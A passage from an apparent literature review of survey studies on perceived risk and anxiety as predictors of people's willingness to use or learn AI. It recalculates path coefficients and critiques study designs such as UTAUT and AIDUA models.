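Studies reach different conclusions about risk partly because they test it alongside different variables. Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi (2026), in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, call perceived risk the primary barrier to AI. Among 119 health workers and students, the path coefficient to intention was −0.19 for perceived risk and 0.23 for usefulness. This is the clearest recent case of risk mattering almost as much as usefulness, though the effect is still modest. Awareness and knowledge of AI was the strongest predictor, at 0.51, but the sample is too small to rank the model's nine predictors reliably. The model also included trust, so controlling for trust doesn't always remove the effect of risk.

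In another study of medical AI, perceived risk seems to reduce acceptance by lowering trust. *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions* (Gu and Zhang, 2026) surveyed 697 people in China, mostly recruited by asking participants on social media to share the questionnaire. People who saw more risk trusted medical AI less (−0.24), and people who trusted it more were more willing to accept it (0.40). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of perceived risk on acceptance of about −0.10.

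The same model has an arrow of 0.11 from perceived risk to attitude, which means that people who saw more risk had a *more* favourable attitude to medical AI. Gu and Zhang had predicted the opposite, and they advise caution because the simple correlation between risk and attitude was −0.008, or practically zero. The positive number appears only when the model holds trust constant. In the raw scores, trust had a correlation of −0.162 with risk and 0.525 with attitude, so the coefficient for risk in a regression with trust is

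(−0.008 − (−0.162 × 0.525)) / (1 − 0.162²) ≈ 0.08.

The model's figure is slightly higher because it also adjusts for measurement error. The coefficient compares people who trust medical AI equally but see different amounts of risk. People who see serious risks but trust the technology as much as those who see few may have another reason to like it, such as large expected benefits. Gu and Zhang's model doesn't include usefulness, so it doesn't test this explanation. The result gives no reason to think that making people more aware of risk would improve their attitude.

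The finding about trust needs similar caution. The diagram has three routes from risk to acceptance:

- Through trust: −0.240 × 0.395 ≈ −0.095
- Through trust and then attitude: −0.240 × 0.608 × 0.397 ≈ −0.058
- Through attitude alone: 0.112 × 0.397 ≈ 0.044

Together they come to about −0.11, so people who see more risk should be slightly less accepting. But the simple correlation between perceived risk and acceptance was 0.05 and not significant, so knowing how much risk someone in this sample saw would not have helped predict whether they would accept medical AI. Part of the difference between the two figures arises because people who saw more risk were also slightly more trusting by temperament.

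The findings also depend on how surveys measure concern about risk. Gu and Zhang measured ethical concerns, which they treat as sources of perceived risk, partly with statements such as "I support establishing more comprehensive AI medical laws". A patient eager to use medical AI could easily agree with that. People with stronger privacy concerns were somewhat more accepting of medical AI (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because those who expect to use it have more reason to think about their data.

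The choice of participants can also hide an effect of risk. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Shamszare (2025), in *User Intent to Use DeekSeep for Healthcare Purposes*, surveyed 556 people who had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in the previous two weeks, so the sample excluded anyone who avoided it completely because of privacy worries. Their risk score combined two statements, one about DeepSeek putting respondents or their work at risk and one about privacy concerns. The first had a loading of 0.96 and the second only 0.62, so the score reflects general danger much more than privacy.

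Low stakes may also make risk less important. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 people an AI-generated video about the Pomodoro method, a way of working in timed blocks. In half of the conditions, chosen at random, a label identified the video as AI-generated. The label made the video seem less authentic but had no direct effect on perceived risk or willingness to adopt the advice. A bad tip about when to take a break does a viewer very little harm, but a similar label on a medical diagnosis might have a larger effect.

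### Which people, or which uses?

Perceived risk poorly predicts which people will use AI, but it may be much better at predicting which uses of AI people will accept. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, mostly of computer and data science, to rate the risk of ten AI applications and their own willingness to adopt each one, both from 1 to 5. The table lists five of the applications.

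| Application | Average perceived risk | Average willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drones that respond to threats | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| Personalized news feeds | 3.29 | 3.17 |
| Smart-home assistant that learns habits | 3.14 | 3.44 |
| Automation in manufacturing | 2.82 | 3.55 |
| Learning platform that adapts to the student | 2.43 | 3.86 |

Across all ten applications, the two averages have a correlation of −0.96. This is far stronger than the −0.21 among health workers, but it isn't directly comparable, because it measures differences between applications, such as drones and learning platforms, rather than between students. Averaging also removes most of the differences between individuals, as it did in the 20-country study of fears about AI in six occupations. The riskier applications may also have seemed less beneficial. Students presumably have more use for a learning platform than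 for an armed drone, so risk may not be what put them off the drone.

When Yu and colleagues asked students about specific risks such as job displacement and misuse, those in computer and data science were more worried than those in other subjects, but they were also more willing to adopt AI applications. They may have been thinking of harm to society when they answered about risks and of their own use when they answered about adoption. Only 23 students were from other subjects, so the comparison is rough.

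Students as a whole also rated risks higher when the questionnaire named them than when it only described a situation in which they could arise. Privacy averaged 3.98 as a named risk, while a smart-home assistant that learns its owner's habits averaged 3.14. Naming a risk draws attention to it, whereas people reading about a convenient product may think more about its benefits. A general question about privacy could therefore overstate how reluctant people would be to choose a particular product.

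Questions about specific uses can also separate harm to the user from harm to other people. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that most surveys measure how risky people find an application without asking what they think could go wrong. They asked 488 Germans about two legal uses of AI, giving advice and settling disputes. A tenant who consults a chatbot about her lease mainly risks bad advice, which she can avoid by going to a lawyer. If her landlord uses AI to prepare his case against her, she has to deal with the result even if she is unwilling to use AI herself.

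## What does anxiety add to usefulness and risk as a predictor?

People who are more anxious about AI are usually less willing to use it. They also tend to trust it less and have a lower opinion of it, so once researchers have measured trust and attitudes, measuring anxiety too does little to improve their predictions of who intends to use AI. Anxiety seems to add more to predictions based on perceived risk, because people who see the same risks can feel very differently about them.

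### Why UTAUT has no arrow from anxiety to intention

Venkatesh and colleagues left computer anxiety out of UTAUT because they expected ease of use to account for its effect. On this view, anxious people are reluctant to use a system because it seems hard to use, so two employees who find it equally easy should be equally willing to use it, even if one is more nervous about computers. As they expected, anxiety had no significant direct effect on intention. They also left out attitude, arguing that it adds nothing once a model includes usefulness and ease of use.

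Venkatesh had already found that people judge how easy an unfamiliar system will be to use from their general feelings about computers, including anxiety, and adjust that judgement as they gain experience. *Why Computer Users Accept New Systems*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that six variables of this kind accounted for 60 percent of the variation in how easy people thought a system was to use.

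The main argument for restoring anxiety as a predictor is that AI anxiety covers more than computer anxiety did. A bookkeeper who is afraid of hitting the wrong key will probably find accounting software hard to use. If she is afraid that AI will replace her, she may still find it easy to use, and that ease may be part of what worries her. Ease of use can't account for the effect of such a fear. Some researchers add that ease of use matters less for AI because people can talk to it.

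### Three places for anxiety

Researchers who restore anxiety put it in different places. The example of a doctor with a new diagnostic tool shows what each choice implies:

- Before usefulness and risk: the doctor is anxious about AI, so the tool seems less useful and more dangerous to her, and she doesn't want to use it.
- Beside them: she thinks the tool is useful and safe, but using it makes her tense, so she avoids it anyway.
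- After them: she judges the tool to be useless or difficult, this makes her anxious, and the anxiety puts her off.

The best-known model in which emotion comes after the other predictors is the Artificially Intelligent Device Use Acceptance (AIDUA) model. Gursoy, Chi and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Consumers acceptance of artificially intelligent (AI) device use in service delivery* for customers who meet AI in places such as hotels. The model has three stages. In the primary appraisal, a guest facing a robot receptionist considers whether it matters to her, influenced by other people's opinions, the fun she expects and how human the robot seems. In the secondary appraisal, she weighs how well it will perform against the effort it will take, and this produces an emotion. In the outcome stage, the emotion leads her to accept or reject the robot.

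*Acceptance of artificial intelligence devices in banking services* surveys about 575 bank customers and extends AIDUA by treating technology anxiety as a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of other relationships. For example, usefulness might matter less to a very anxious customer.

Where researchers place anxiety in a model can change its estimated effect even if the data stay the same. In the invented example used earlier to explain structural equation models, anxiety came first and had a total effect of −0.29, of which only −0.05 was direct. If a researcher reversed the arrow from anxiety to usefulness, so that usefulness affected anxiety, all three coefficients would stay the same, but anxiety's total effect would be only −0.05. The researcher would then attribute the rest of the correlation to usefulness.

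### Anxiety before risk and attitude

In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees*, Noheda, Ramírez and colleagues (2026) put anxiety early in their model. They surveyed 357 psychology students, 84 percent of them women, about AI tools for mental health care, such as systems that predict a patient's risk or support clinical decisions. The students filled in the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS), which measures anxiety about AI in general.

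In the model, more anxious students see more risk (0.37), and both anxiety and perceived risk go with a less favourable attitude to AI (−0.28 and −0.30). Students with a more favourable attitude score higher on "acceptance" (0.42), which combines usefulness, enjoyment, trust and social influence. Those with higher acceptance are more likely to intend to use the tools (0.67). The model also has some smaller paths through ease of use and how often students already use AI.

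Anxiety is therefore linked to attitude both directly and through perceived risk, and the two routes add up to −0.28 + (0.37 × −0.30) ≈ −0.39. The route through risk accounts for a little over a quarter of this total, so most of the link between anxiety and attitude would remain among students who perceived equal risk.

Across all routes, the indirect effect of anxiety on intention was −0.20, with a 95 percent interval from −0.26 to −0.15. A student one standard deviation above average in anxiety would be about a fifth of a standard deviation below average in intention, or at roughly the 42nd percentile. The effect is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the interval excludes zero. If anxiety had no other link with intention, it would account for about 4 percent of the variation. The whole model accounts for 61 percent, mainly because acceptance strongly predicts intention.

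The final model has no direct arrow from anxiety to intention, so the indirect effect of −0.20 is also the total effect. Its exact size is a little uncertain. Multiplying the coefficients that Noheda and colleagues list for the arrows gives about −0.16, so either the diagram has another arrow or one of the numbers is wrong. They also removed non-significant arrows and then estimated the final model on the same students, which tends to make the remaining effects look stronger.

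Ease of use mediates very little of this effect. Noheda and colleagues combined ease of use and facilitating conditions into one score, which by their figures accounts for only about −0.03 of the −0.20. That counts against UTAUT's explanation, at least for these students.

In this sample, anxiety was related to students' intentions to use mental health tools but not to how much they already used AI. Students who used AI often found it much more useful than those who used it rarely, but they were no less anxious.

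### The same total effect in a study with a null result

*Dual mediating effects of anxiety to use and acceptance attitude* (Cho and Seo, 2024) seems to contradict this finding. Cho and Seo surveyed 180 nursing students in South Korea, using four anxiety items adapted from Venkatesh's work. Their model starts with perception of AI, meaning how prepared students feel for it and how they expect it to affect their profession. In the model, perception affects anxiety, anxiety affects attitude, and all three directly affect intention to use AI.

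Anxiety correlated with intention at −0.28. But among students with the same perception and attitude, a one-point difference in anxiety on the five-point scale went with a difference of only 0.09 points in intention, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). The model has three indirect routes from perception to intention:

| Route from perception to intention | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
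| Through anxiety alone | 0.038 | −0.007 to 0.098 |
| Through attitude alone | 0.133 | 0.047 to 0.239 |
| Through anxiety and then attitude | 0.026 | 0.004 to 0.066 |

Of the three intervals, only the first includes zero. Students who thought well of AI were less anxious, less anxious students liked AI more, and students who liked it more were more likely to intend to use it. Apart from this indirect link through liking AI, anxiety had no clear link with intention to use it.

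Anxiety's direct effect is about −0.11 standard deviations, and its effect through attitude is about −0.08. The total, −0.19, is almost the same as the −0.20 that Noheda and colleagues found. The studies appear to disagree because Noheda and colleagues tested the sum of all the routes from anxiety to intention, whereas Cho and Seo tested the effect that remained after accounting for attitude.

A null result from 180 students is also weak evidence that the direct effect is zero, because the interval includes a standardised effect of −0.25. The three intention items were not very consistent with one another (alpha = 0.68), which weakens correlations. Correcting for random error changes the correlation from −0.28 to about −0.36, not far from the pooled estimate of −0.41 among health workers.

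### Anxiety after appraisal

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI-Assisted Learning Acceptance Among Vocational Students*, applied AIDUA to 1,059 Chinese students who had used AI for learning. In the primary appraisal, students judge how humanlike AI seems and how often it "hallucinates", or gives plausible but wrong answers. Anxiety and trust come next, followed by satisfaction and the intention to continue using AI.

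Anxiety had a correlation of −0.39 with this intention, but the direct path was only −0.12. The other coefficients show where the rest went:

- Through trust and then satisfaction: −0.28 × 0.78 × 0.65 ≈ −0.14
- Through satisfaction alone: −0.11 × 0.65 ≈ −0.07
- Through trust alone: −0.28 × 0.21 ≈ −0.06

These come to −0.27, so more than two-thirds of the total effect runs through trust and satisfaction.

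Anxiety predicted students' intention to continue using AI better than noticing hallucinations did, though the hallucinations may have caused the anxiety. Students who noticed more hallucinations tended to be more anxious (a correlation of 0.66), but noticing them correlated only weakly with the intention to continue (−0.18). Perhaps students who use AI skilfully catch more of its mistakes without being put off by them.

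*Exploring the determinants of AIGC usage intention* (Bai and Yang, 2025) kept closer to the original AIDUA. Among 968 users of ChatGPT or DeepSeek, those who found the tool more useful had fewer negative emotions (−0.446), and those with more negative emotions were less willing to use it (−0.256). Only three of the nine emotion items were about anxiety. The others were about frustration and irritation, for instance at slow responses, so the result may reflect annoyance more than fear.

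This study also shows a weakness of AIDUA. In the model, usefulness can affect intention only through emotion, an indirect effect of about 0.11 (−0.446 × −0.256). Yet Bai and Yang estimate the correlation between usefulness and intention at about 0.81. People evidently want to use a helpful tool for reasons other than how calm it makes them feel. The data also warrant caution because Bai and Yang date part of the survey to April 2023, before the company DeepSeek existed.

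### Anxiety and risk can pull in opposite directions

In *Explaining Loyalty to Generative AI*, Arpaci, Sahin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,050 people aged 18 to 28 in Türkiye about planning trips with AI. They modelled anxiety and perceived risk as separate predictors of attitude. More anxious users had a less favourable attitude (path coefficient −0.274), but users who saw more risk had a more favourable one (0.242).

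The simple correlations with attitude were weaker, at −0.156 for anxiety and 0.115 for risk. Both grow when the other variable is held constant because anxiety and risk correlate at 0.476. Some anxious people are well aware of the risks, and in this sample awareness of risk went with a better attitude. Comparing people who see equal risk removes this influence and shows the effect of anxiety more clearly.

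For the same reason, risk and anxiety scores predict attitude better together than their separate results suggest. Risk alone accounts for 1.3 percent of the variation in attitude and anxiety alone for 2.4 percent, but together they account for 7.1 percent. Anxiety clearly adds something to risk here, though about 93 percent of the variation remains unexplained.

Arpaci and colleagues suggest that people who care more about their travel plans may both notice more risks and value the tool more, but they didn't measure this. In Gu and Zhang's study of medical AI, perceived risk also predicted a more positive attitude. Both results suggest that a questionnaire that mixes fear with judgements of risk could hide part of the effect of fear.

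The study also distinguished the intention to continue using an AI platform from loyalty, which it measured as emotional attachment to the platform and its personal importance. Anxiety had an indirect effect of −0.152 on the intention to continue and −0.111 on loyalty. The effect on loyalty has to be weaker because, in the model, anxiety affects loyalty only through the intention to continue, so the first figure is multiplied by another number below 1. The simple correlations are also weak, at −0.167 and −0.114. Everyone in the sample already used generative AI at least twice a week, so the sample excluded people too anxious to use it.

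Şeker and Kılınç (2026), in *The Mediating Role of Perceived Risk*, tested whether anxiety about AI makes people less willing to shop online by raising the risk they perceive. They surveyed 427 consumers in Türkiye who shop on sites that use AI, for example to recommend products. The four AIAS dimensions together accounted for 25 percent of the variation in perceived risk. But people who perceived more risk were no less willing to shop online (0.094, not significant), so anxiety didn't appear to reduce willingness this way.

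Şeker and Kılınç conclude that AI anxiety does little to raise perceived risk. In their figures, however, anxiety and risk appear to be related, while risk appears to matter little to shoppers. The outcome they measured was intention to shop online, which someone may do without thinking about AI.

### Comparing the studies

In UTAUT, anxiety matters because it makes technology seem hard to use. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* (Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul, 2026) returns to this idea by examining self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can use AI, among 876 trainee teachers in Türkiye. More anxious trainees were less confident (−0.45), and more confident trainees were more accepting of generative AI (0.47). Lower confidence accounted for −0.21 of anxiety's total effect of −0.55 on acceptance, leaving a direct effect of −0.34.

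| Study | Sample | Place of anxiety | Direct effect | Indirect effect | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noheda and colleagues | 357 psychology students | Before risk and attitude | Not in the model | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Cho and Seo | 180 nursing students | After perception, before attitude | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,059 vocational students | After appraisal, beside trust | −0.12 | −0.27 | 0.76 |
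| Bai and Yang | 968 chatbot users | After usefulness and ease | −0.26 (all negative emotions) | None | Not given |
| Arpaci and colleagues | 1,050 young AI users | Beside risk, before attitude | Not in the model | −0.15 (continued use); −0.11 (loyalty) | 0.62; 0.55 |
| Şeker and Kılınç | 427 online shoppers | Before risk and beside it | −0.23 (learning only) | Not significant | 0.04 |
| Çelik Demirci and colleagues | 876 trainee teachers | Before self-efficacy | −0.34 | −0.21 | 0.48 |

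Effects are in standard deviations. The effects for Cho and Seo, the indirect effect for Ye and colleagues, and the *R*² for Çelik Demirci and colleagues were calculated from the published figures.

A model can have a high *R*² even if anxiety contributes little to it. Ye and colleagues' model explains 76 percent of the variation in intention, but mostly because satisfied students want to continue. The largest direct effect of anxiety comes from the study of trainee teachers. That study's model includes neither attitude nor trust, and the effect may shrink if researchers add them.

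When Çelik Demirci and colleagues re-estimated their model to correct for random error in the answers, the direct effect of anxiety shrank from −0.34 to −0.10 and was no longer significant. They take this as a sign that self-efficacy may account for nearly all of anxiety's effect. But the *p*-value of 0.845 implies a margin of error of about 1 in either direction, so the new estimate is consistent with both no direct effect and the original −0.34.

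### How much does anxiety add once attitude is known?

The published correlations let us calculate how much of the variation in the outcome is explained by anxiety alone, and how much anxiety adds to a prediction that already uses other variables.

| Study | Anxiety alone | Other variables | Added by anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaci and colleagues (continued use) | 3% | Attitude | 0.2 points |
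| Cho and Seo | 8% | Perception of AI, attitude | 1.1 points |
| Ye and colleagues | 15% | Trust, satisfaction | 1.4 points |
| Çelik Demirci and colleagues | 30% | Self-efficacy | 9 points |

Once a model includes attitude, or trust and satisfaction, anxiety adds between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. A company that only wants to predict who will use its chatbot could leave anxiety out of its questionnaire and ask whether people like and trust the product.

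This is a hard test for anxiety, however, because attitude is sometimes very close to intention. Arpaci and colleagues measured attitude with items such as "Using this AI platform is a good idea", and estimated its correlation with the intention to continue at about 0.87 after allowing for random error. With a correlation that high, almost any other predictor would look redundant. In the Korean study, attitude and intention correlated at only 0.43, but anxiety still added little.

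Attitude can also overlap with anxiety. The attitude scale that Noheda and colleagues used covers feelings about AI as well as thoughts and behaviour. Controlling for such a score also controls for part of the anxiety, so a small remaining effect of anxiety doesn't show that it is unimportant.

There is less evidence on whether anxiety helps predict intention beyond what usefulness already predicts. None of these studies repeats UTAUT's test by treating anxiety, usefulness and ease of use as separate direct predictors of intention. Noheda and colleagues treat usefulness as part of acceptance, and Bai and Yang don't test a direct effect of usefulness on intention. The best available figure still comes from Dingel and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which anxiety accounted for about 10 percent of the explained variation, but it is based on three samples. Averages may also understate the role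 of anxiety if it discourages some people and motivates others.

### Do single dimensions predict better than the total?

Most of these studies use a single anxiety score. Şeker and Kılınç entered the four AIAS dimensions separately, and only learning anxiety predicted a lower intention to shop online (−0.231). Job replacement (0.112), sociotechnical blindness (0.051) and AI configuration (−0.092) had no significant effect.

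A total anxiety score would have partly hidden this. Judging by the correlations that Şeker and Kılınç report, learning anxiety alone correlates with intention at about −0.15, while a total of all the items would correlate at only about −0.10. Scoring the dimensions separately improves prediction only slightly, since all four and perceived risk together account for just 4 percent of the variation in intention. The path of −0.231 is stronger than the simple correlation because it holds scores on the other dimensions constant. The four dimensions overlap heavily, so the estimate for each is imprecise.

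Şeker and Kılınç offer a sensible explanation for the difference between anxiety about learning and anxiety about job replacement. People who doubt they can learn to use a shop's AI tools may find shopping there harder. Fear of losing a job to AI concerns people as workers and gives them no reason to stop buying things online.

This result counts against the argument that AI's new dangers require a new place for anxiety in models of technology use. Learning anxiety is the dimension closest to the old computer anxiety, and the fears specific to AI had no clear effect. Şeker and Kılınç didn't measure ease of use, so ease of use might explain the effect of learning anxiety, as UTAUT's developers would expect.

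Separate dimensions of anxiety may be less useful for predicting a general opinion of AI. In Juranek and Pochwatko's Polish sample, all four had similar correlations with attitude, so a total score would have done about as well as any one of them. Separate dimensions are more likely to help predict responses to a particular use of AI that only one of the fears concerns. For instance, a study of care robots could test whether AI configuration, the fear of humanoid machines, predicts refusal better than the total score.

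## When do anxious people use or learn AI more?

People who fear that AI will replace them are often somewhat more motivated to learn about it, while people who feel anxious about learning it are usually less motivated. A few studies also find that people with certain fears are more willing to use AI. These positive links are mostly weak, and nearly all come from surveys in Asia, mainly of students.

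### Anxiety that helps and anxiety that hinders

In 1960, the psychologists Richard Alpert and Ralph Haber distinguished *facilitating anxiety*, which improves a student's work, from *debilitating anxiety*, which impairs it. They scored the two separately in their questionnaire about exams because a student could have a lot of both or little of either. Anxiety might lead one student to revise for fear of failing and another to put off revising because opening the book reminds him of the exam.

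The effect of anxiety on AI use may depend on what a person fears. Skipping a training session relieves someone who is anxious about learning AI, but not a bookkeeper who fears that AI will replace her. AI can also help people avoid something else that makes them anxious. According to *The More Anxious, the More Dependent?*, high-school students who are more anxious about maths are more willing to use AI tools for it.

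But fear of replacement doesn't always lead to effort. Protection motivation theory, which researchers often use to study responses to health risks, holds that people act against a threat if they think it is serious and likely to affect them. They must also believe that the action would work (*response efficacy*) and that they could manage it (*self-efficacy*). A bookkeeper who expects her firm to automate her job whatever she learns has little reason to take a course. *When AI threatens future careers* points out that students can hardly influence how fast AI develops or what employers do with it, and that people tend to avoid threats they see as beyond their control.

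### Which fears go with learning?

In Wang and Wang's original sample, people with higher total scores on the AI Anxiety Scale (AIAS) were slightly more motivated to learn professional skills (a correlation of +0.19). Anxiety accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in motivation, and the total score doesn't show which fears were responsible.

*What drives students' AI learning behavior* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) separates anxiety about learning AI from anxiety about job replacement. It also distinguishes intrinsic motivation, which comes from interest in a subject, from extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards or penalties. According to a summary in *Mental health practitioners' perceptions and adoption intentions of AI-enabled technologies*, students who were more anxious about learning AI had less motivation of both kinds. Those who were more anxious about job replacement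 had more extrinsic motivation but no more intrinsic motivation, so they may have wanted to learn AI only to stay employable.

This kind of pressure seems common. In a study reported by Fortune (2025), many Chinese university students used AI because they felt pressured or ashamed, not because they enjoyed it.

The same kind of fear can also have opposite effects. Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 591 Chinese students whether they saw AI as a challenge that could help them grow or as a hindrance to their goals. Students who saw a challenge were more motivated to learn and less likely to avoid learning, while those who saw a hindrance were less motivated and more likely to avoid it. Learning anxiety was associated mainly with seeing AI as a hindrance. Job replacement anxiety was associated with both views and was linked to learning only through them, so its overall effect could be positive or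 negative depending on which view was more common in a group.

Confidence may also matter. *Threat-related AI anxiety and engagement in live-streamed AI courses* (Lei, Zou and Wang, 2026) surveyed 487 Chinese adults who had recently taken a live online course on AI. It combined AIAS items on job replacement and sociotechnical blindness into one anxiety score. People with higher scores had more extrinsic motivation to learn AI (a correlation of 0.29) and were more engaged in their course (0.20), but they were less confident about learning AI (−0.29). Less confident people tended to be less engaged, which partly lowers the overall correlation between anxiety and engagement. Based on the published correlations, it would be about 0.28 among equally confident people.

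Everyone in this sample had already joined a course. If fear drives some people to enrol and puts others off, a survey of those who enrolled will mostly include the first group. A fairer test would invite a random sample of workers to a course and compare the fears of those who came and those who didn't.

Wu and He (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students*, tested protection motivation theory on 350 undergraduates. Students who were more anxious, or who felt more able to learn AI, were more motivated to improve their AI skills. But the belief that learning AI would help them cope with the future had no clear direct link with motivation. This fits poorly with the theory, which holds that people act because they expect the action to work. Wu and He also looked for combinations of conditions associated with a strong intention to learn. One combined anxiety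 with confidence in learning AI or in its benefits, so anxiety may help mainly when students also hold such beliefs.

### Which fears go with use?

Evidence that anxious people learn more about AI doesn't show that they will use it more. A worried illustrator might study image generators to find out how they could threaten her work and still refuse to use one.

*Understanding AI anxiety and GAI adoption among university students in Thailand* (Ajah, Sakolvieng and Numgaroonaroonroj, 2026) analysed 400 of 450 questionnaires collected from undergraduates in Bangkok. Students intended more strongly to use generative AI if they had more of the anxiety called sociotechnical blindness (a path coefficient of 0.261) or worried more about job replacement (0.159). The questionnaire didn't measure learning anxiety, the dimension most likely to discourage people from using AI.

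Other results from this study cast doubt on these findings. Students who found AI more useful were *less* inclined to use it, contrary to nearly all other research. The path coefficient for usefulness was −0.653, although its simple correlation with intention to use AI was only −0.126. A regression based on the published correlations gives coefficients of about −0.2 for usefulness, 0.3 for sociotechnical blindness and 0.2 for job replacement, so the positive links with anxiety don't depend on the implausible −0.653.

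A bigger worry is that so many of the correlations run in the opposite direction from usual. Usefulness, confidence and university support normally go with a stronger intention to use AI, but here all three correlate negatively with it, while both kinds of anxiety correlate positively. Accidentally reversing the intention scores would produce results like these. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, but the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

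Some support comes from Indonesia. In *Pengaruh Kecemasan AI terhadap Penggunaan AI Dimoderasi oleh Motivasi Belajar pada Mahasiswa* ("The effect of AI anxiety on AI use, moderated by learning motivation, among students"), Hanifa, Sudarno and Sabandi (2026) found that more anxious trainee teachers used AI more, whatever their motivation to learn. They interpret this as a way of adapting. But relying on AI for assignments might also make students anxious.

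### Evidence that fear reduces motivation

Yamada, Kursim and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention*, studied 9,117 Japanese workers who had used AI. To separate the effect of fear from the effect of being an anxious or discontented person, they relied on differences in anxiety that come from people's occupations, using indices of each occupation's exposure to AI and automation. They estimated that fear of replacement made workers less engaged and more inclined to quit, though middle-aged workers tended to stay in their jobs.

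The method assumes that exposure to AI affects engagement only by making people anxious. That is doubtful, because clerical jobs are among the most exposed and may be less engaging for other reasons. The study also measured engagement with a person's current job. An accounts clerk who expects AI to replace him could lose interest in his work and spend his evenings learning to program, which would fit both this study's findings and those on extrinsic motivation.

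*The relationship between AI anxiety and academic motivation among university students* finds that more anxious students have less academic motivation, and suggests that worry uses up the mental resources they need for learning. Even so, a student who thinks AI has made her degree worthless might study less for it but spend more time learning about AI.

People may also feel anxious about AI without acting on it. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students' average agreement that AI made them anxious about their careers was 4.54 out of 7, but their average agreement that it had led or motivated them to learn new skills was 3.61. These averages don't show whether the students who learned new skills were the more anxious ones.

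### Three explanations for the positive links

Anxiety may motivate people to use or learn AI. Alternatively, using AI could give people more to fear, or the anxiety items could partly measure a belief that AI is powerful, which would also make AI seem worth learning.

**Using AI gives people more to fear.** In *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 409 Chinese students who used AI at least once a week. Learning anxiety, which they treated as the outcome, was positively associated with both "algorithm aversion" (distrust of algorithms and a wish to avoid them) and "algorithm appreciation" (a readiness to value and rely on them). The coefficient for aversion (0.576) was much larger than that for appreciation (0.156).

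Lu and colleagues suggest that students who value AI use it more, and so feel more pressure to write good prompts, check the answers and keep up with new tools. Their model doesn't include how much each student used AI, so it doesn't test this explanation. Some respondents may also have agreed with most statements regardless of content. The published figures imply a slight positive correlation between appreciation and aversion, about 0.13, where one might expect a negative one.

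In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026), a survey of 2,257 employees, people who expected AI to change their work used it more often and for longer, perhaps because they had seen what it could do. Those who feared losing status tended to use it less, but this result was not consistently significant. Gallup, however, found that young people who used AI daily were less than half as likely as non-users to say that it made them anxious. Using AI might increase worry about jobs while making AI itself less intimidating.

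**The items measure belief in AI's power.** Someone who agrees that she is "afraid that AI will replace someone's job" may be predicting job losses without feeling afraid. In Lei and colleagues' survey, an item for extrinsic motivation was about whether AI skills give people an advantage in finding a job. Anyone who expects AI to transform the job market has reason to agree with both statements. This shared belief could explain part of the 0.29 correlation between fear and motivation.

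People who believe AI is powerful don't always fear that it will replace them, though. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* argues that students may notice that AI does a task faster than they can without concluding that it threatens their future occupation. Researchers could therefore ask separately what people think AI will be able to do and how tense they feel about it.

The explanations make different predictions:

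| Explanation | If fear rises but belief in AI's power doesn't | If researchers give people AI at random | Among people who think AI equally powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety motivates | People learn or use AI more | Fear need not change | The link remains |
| Using AI gives people more to fear | Learning and use don't change | Fear rises | The link remains |
| The items measure belief in AI's power | Learning and use don't change | Scores rise only if AI impresses people | The link disappears |

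The experiment in *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* could be extended to test the first column. It randomized 314 people and found that stories about AI controlling humans increased anxiety about job replacement, by an amount that depended on how useful people found AI. A follow-up could offer all participants a free AI course and record who attends. It would also need a group that reads about an equally capable AI under human control, because a story about AI controlling humans probably makes AI seem more powerful as well as more frightening.

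### How a total score can hide opposite effects

If fear of being replaced draws people towards AI and fear of learning to use it pushes them away, a total anxiety score can make anxiety look irrelevant. In an invented example, a company offers an AI course to 400 employees in four groups of 100. The table shows the share of each group that signs up.

| | Low fear of replacement | High fear of replacement |
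|---|---|---|
| Low fear of learning | 40% | 60% |
| High fear of learning | 20% | 40% |

Fear of replacement raises sign-ups by 20 percentage points in both rows, and fear of learning lowers them by 20 points in both columns. If both fears count equally towards the total, the 200 employees with one high score and one low score have the same medium total. Of these, 80 sign up, or 40 percent, which is the same rate as among employees with low or high totals, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that anxiety made no difference to sign-ups.

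The same thing can happen with correlations. Suppose the two fears correlate with each other at 0.5 and have standardised coefficients of +0.30 and −0.30 for willingness to learn. As separate predictors in the same regression, they account for 9 percent of the variation in willingness, but a single score that adds them together accounts for none.

The effects wouldn't cancel exactly in the AIAS, because eight items are about learning and only six are about job replacement. In the company example, the total score would therefore have a weak negative link with signing up, and the researcher might conclude that anxiety was a minor obstacle. Şeker and Kılınç found a hint of such a split among online shoppers, with a negative coefficient for learning anxiety and a positive but non-significant one for job replacement.

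Even with separate scores for each AIAS dimension, a small survey may not show whether two fears have opposite effects. The dimensions overlap, so relatively few people score high on one and low on another, and researchers need enough of these people to distinguish the effects.

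## Does anxiety keep people from using AI, or does using AI reduce anxiety?

Either could be true, or both, and a one-time questionnaire can't show which. Experiments offer better evidence. In one, managers who watched a video about AI replacing workers became much less willing to introduce AI. In another, people who did a few tasks with ChatGPT were less likely than others to see AI as a threat. But these experiments measured opinions and plans more than fear, and there is little evidence on how AI anxiety changes over time.

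### Why one questionnaire can't show which came first

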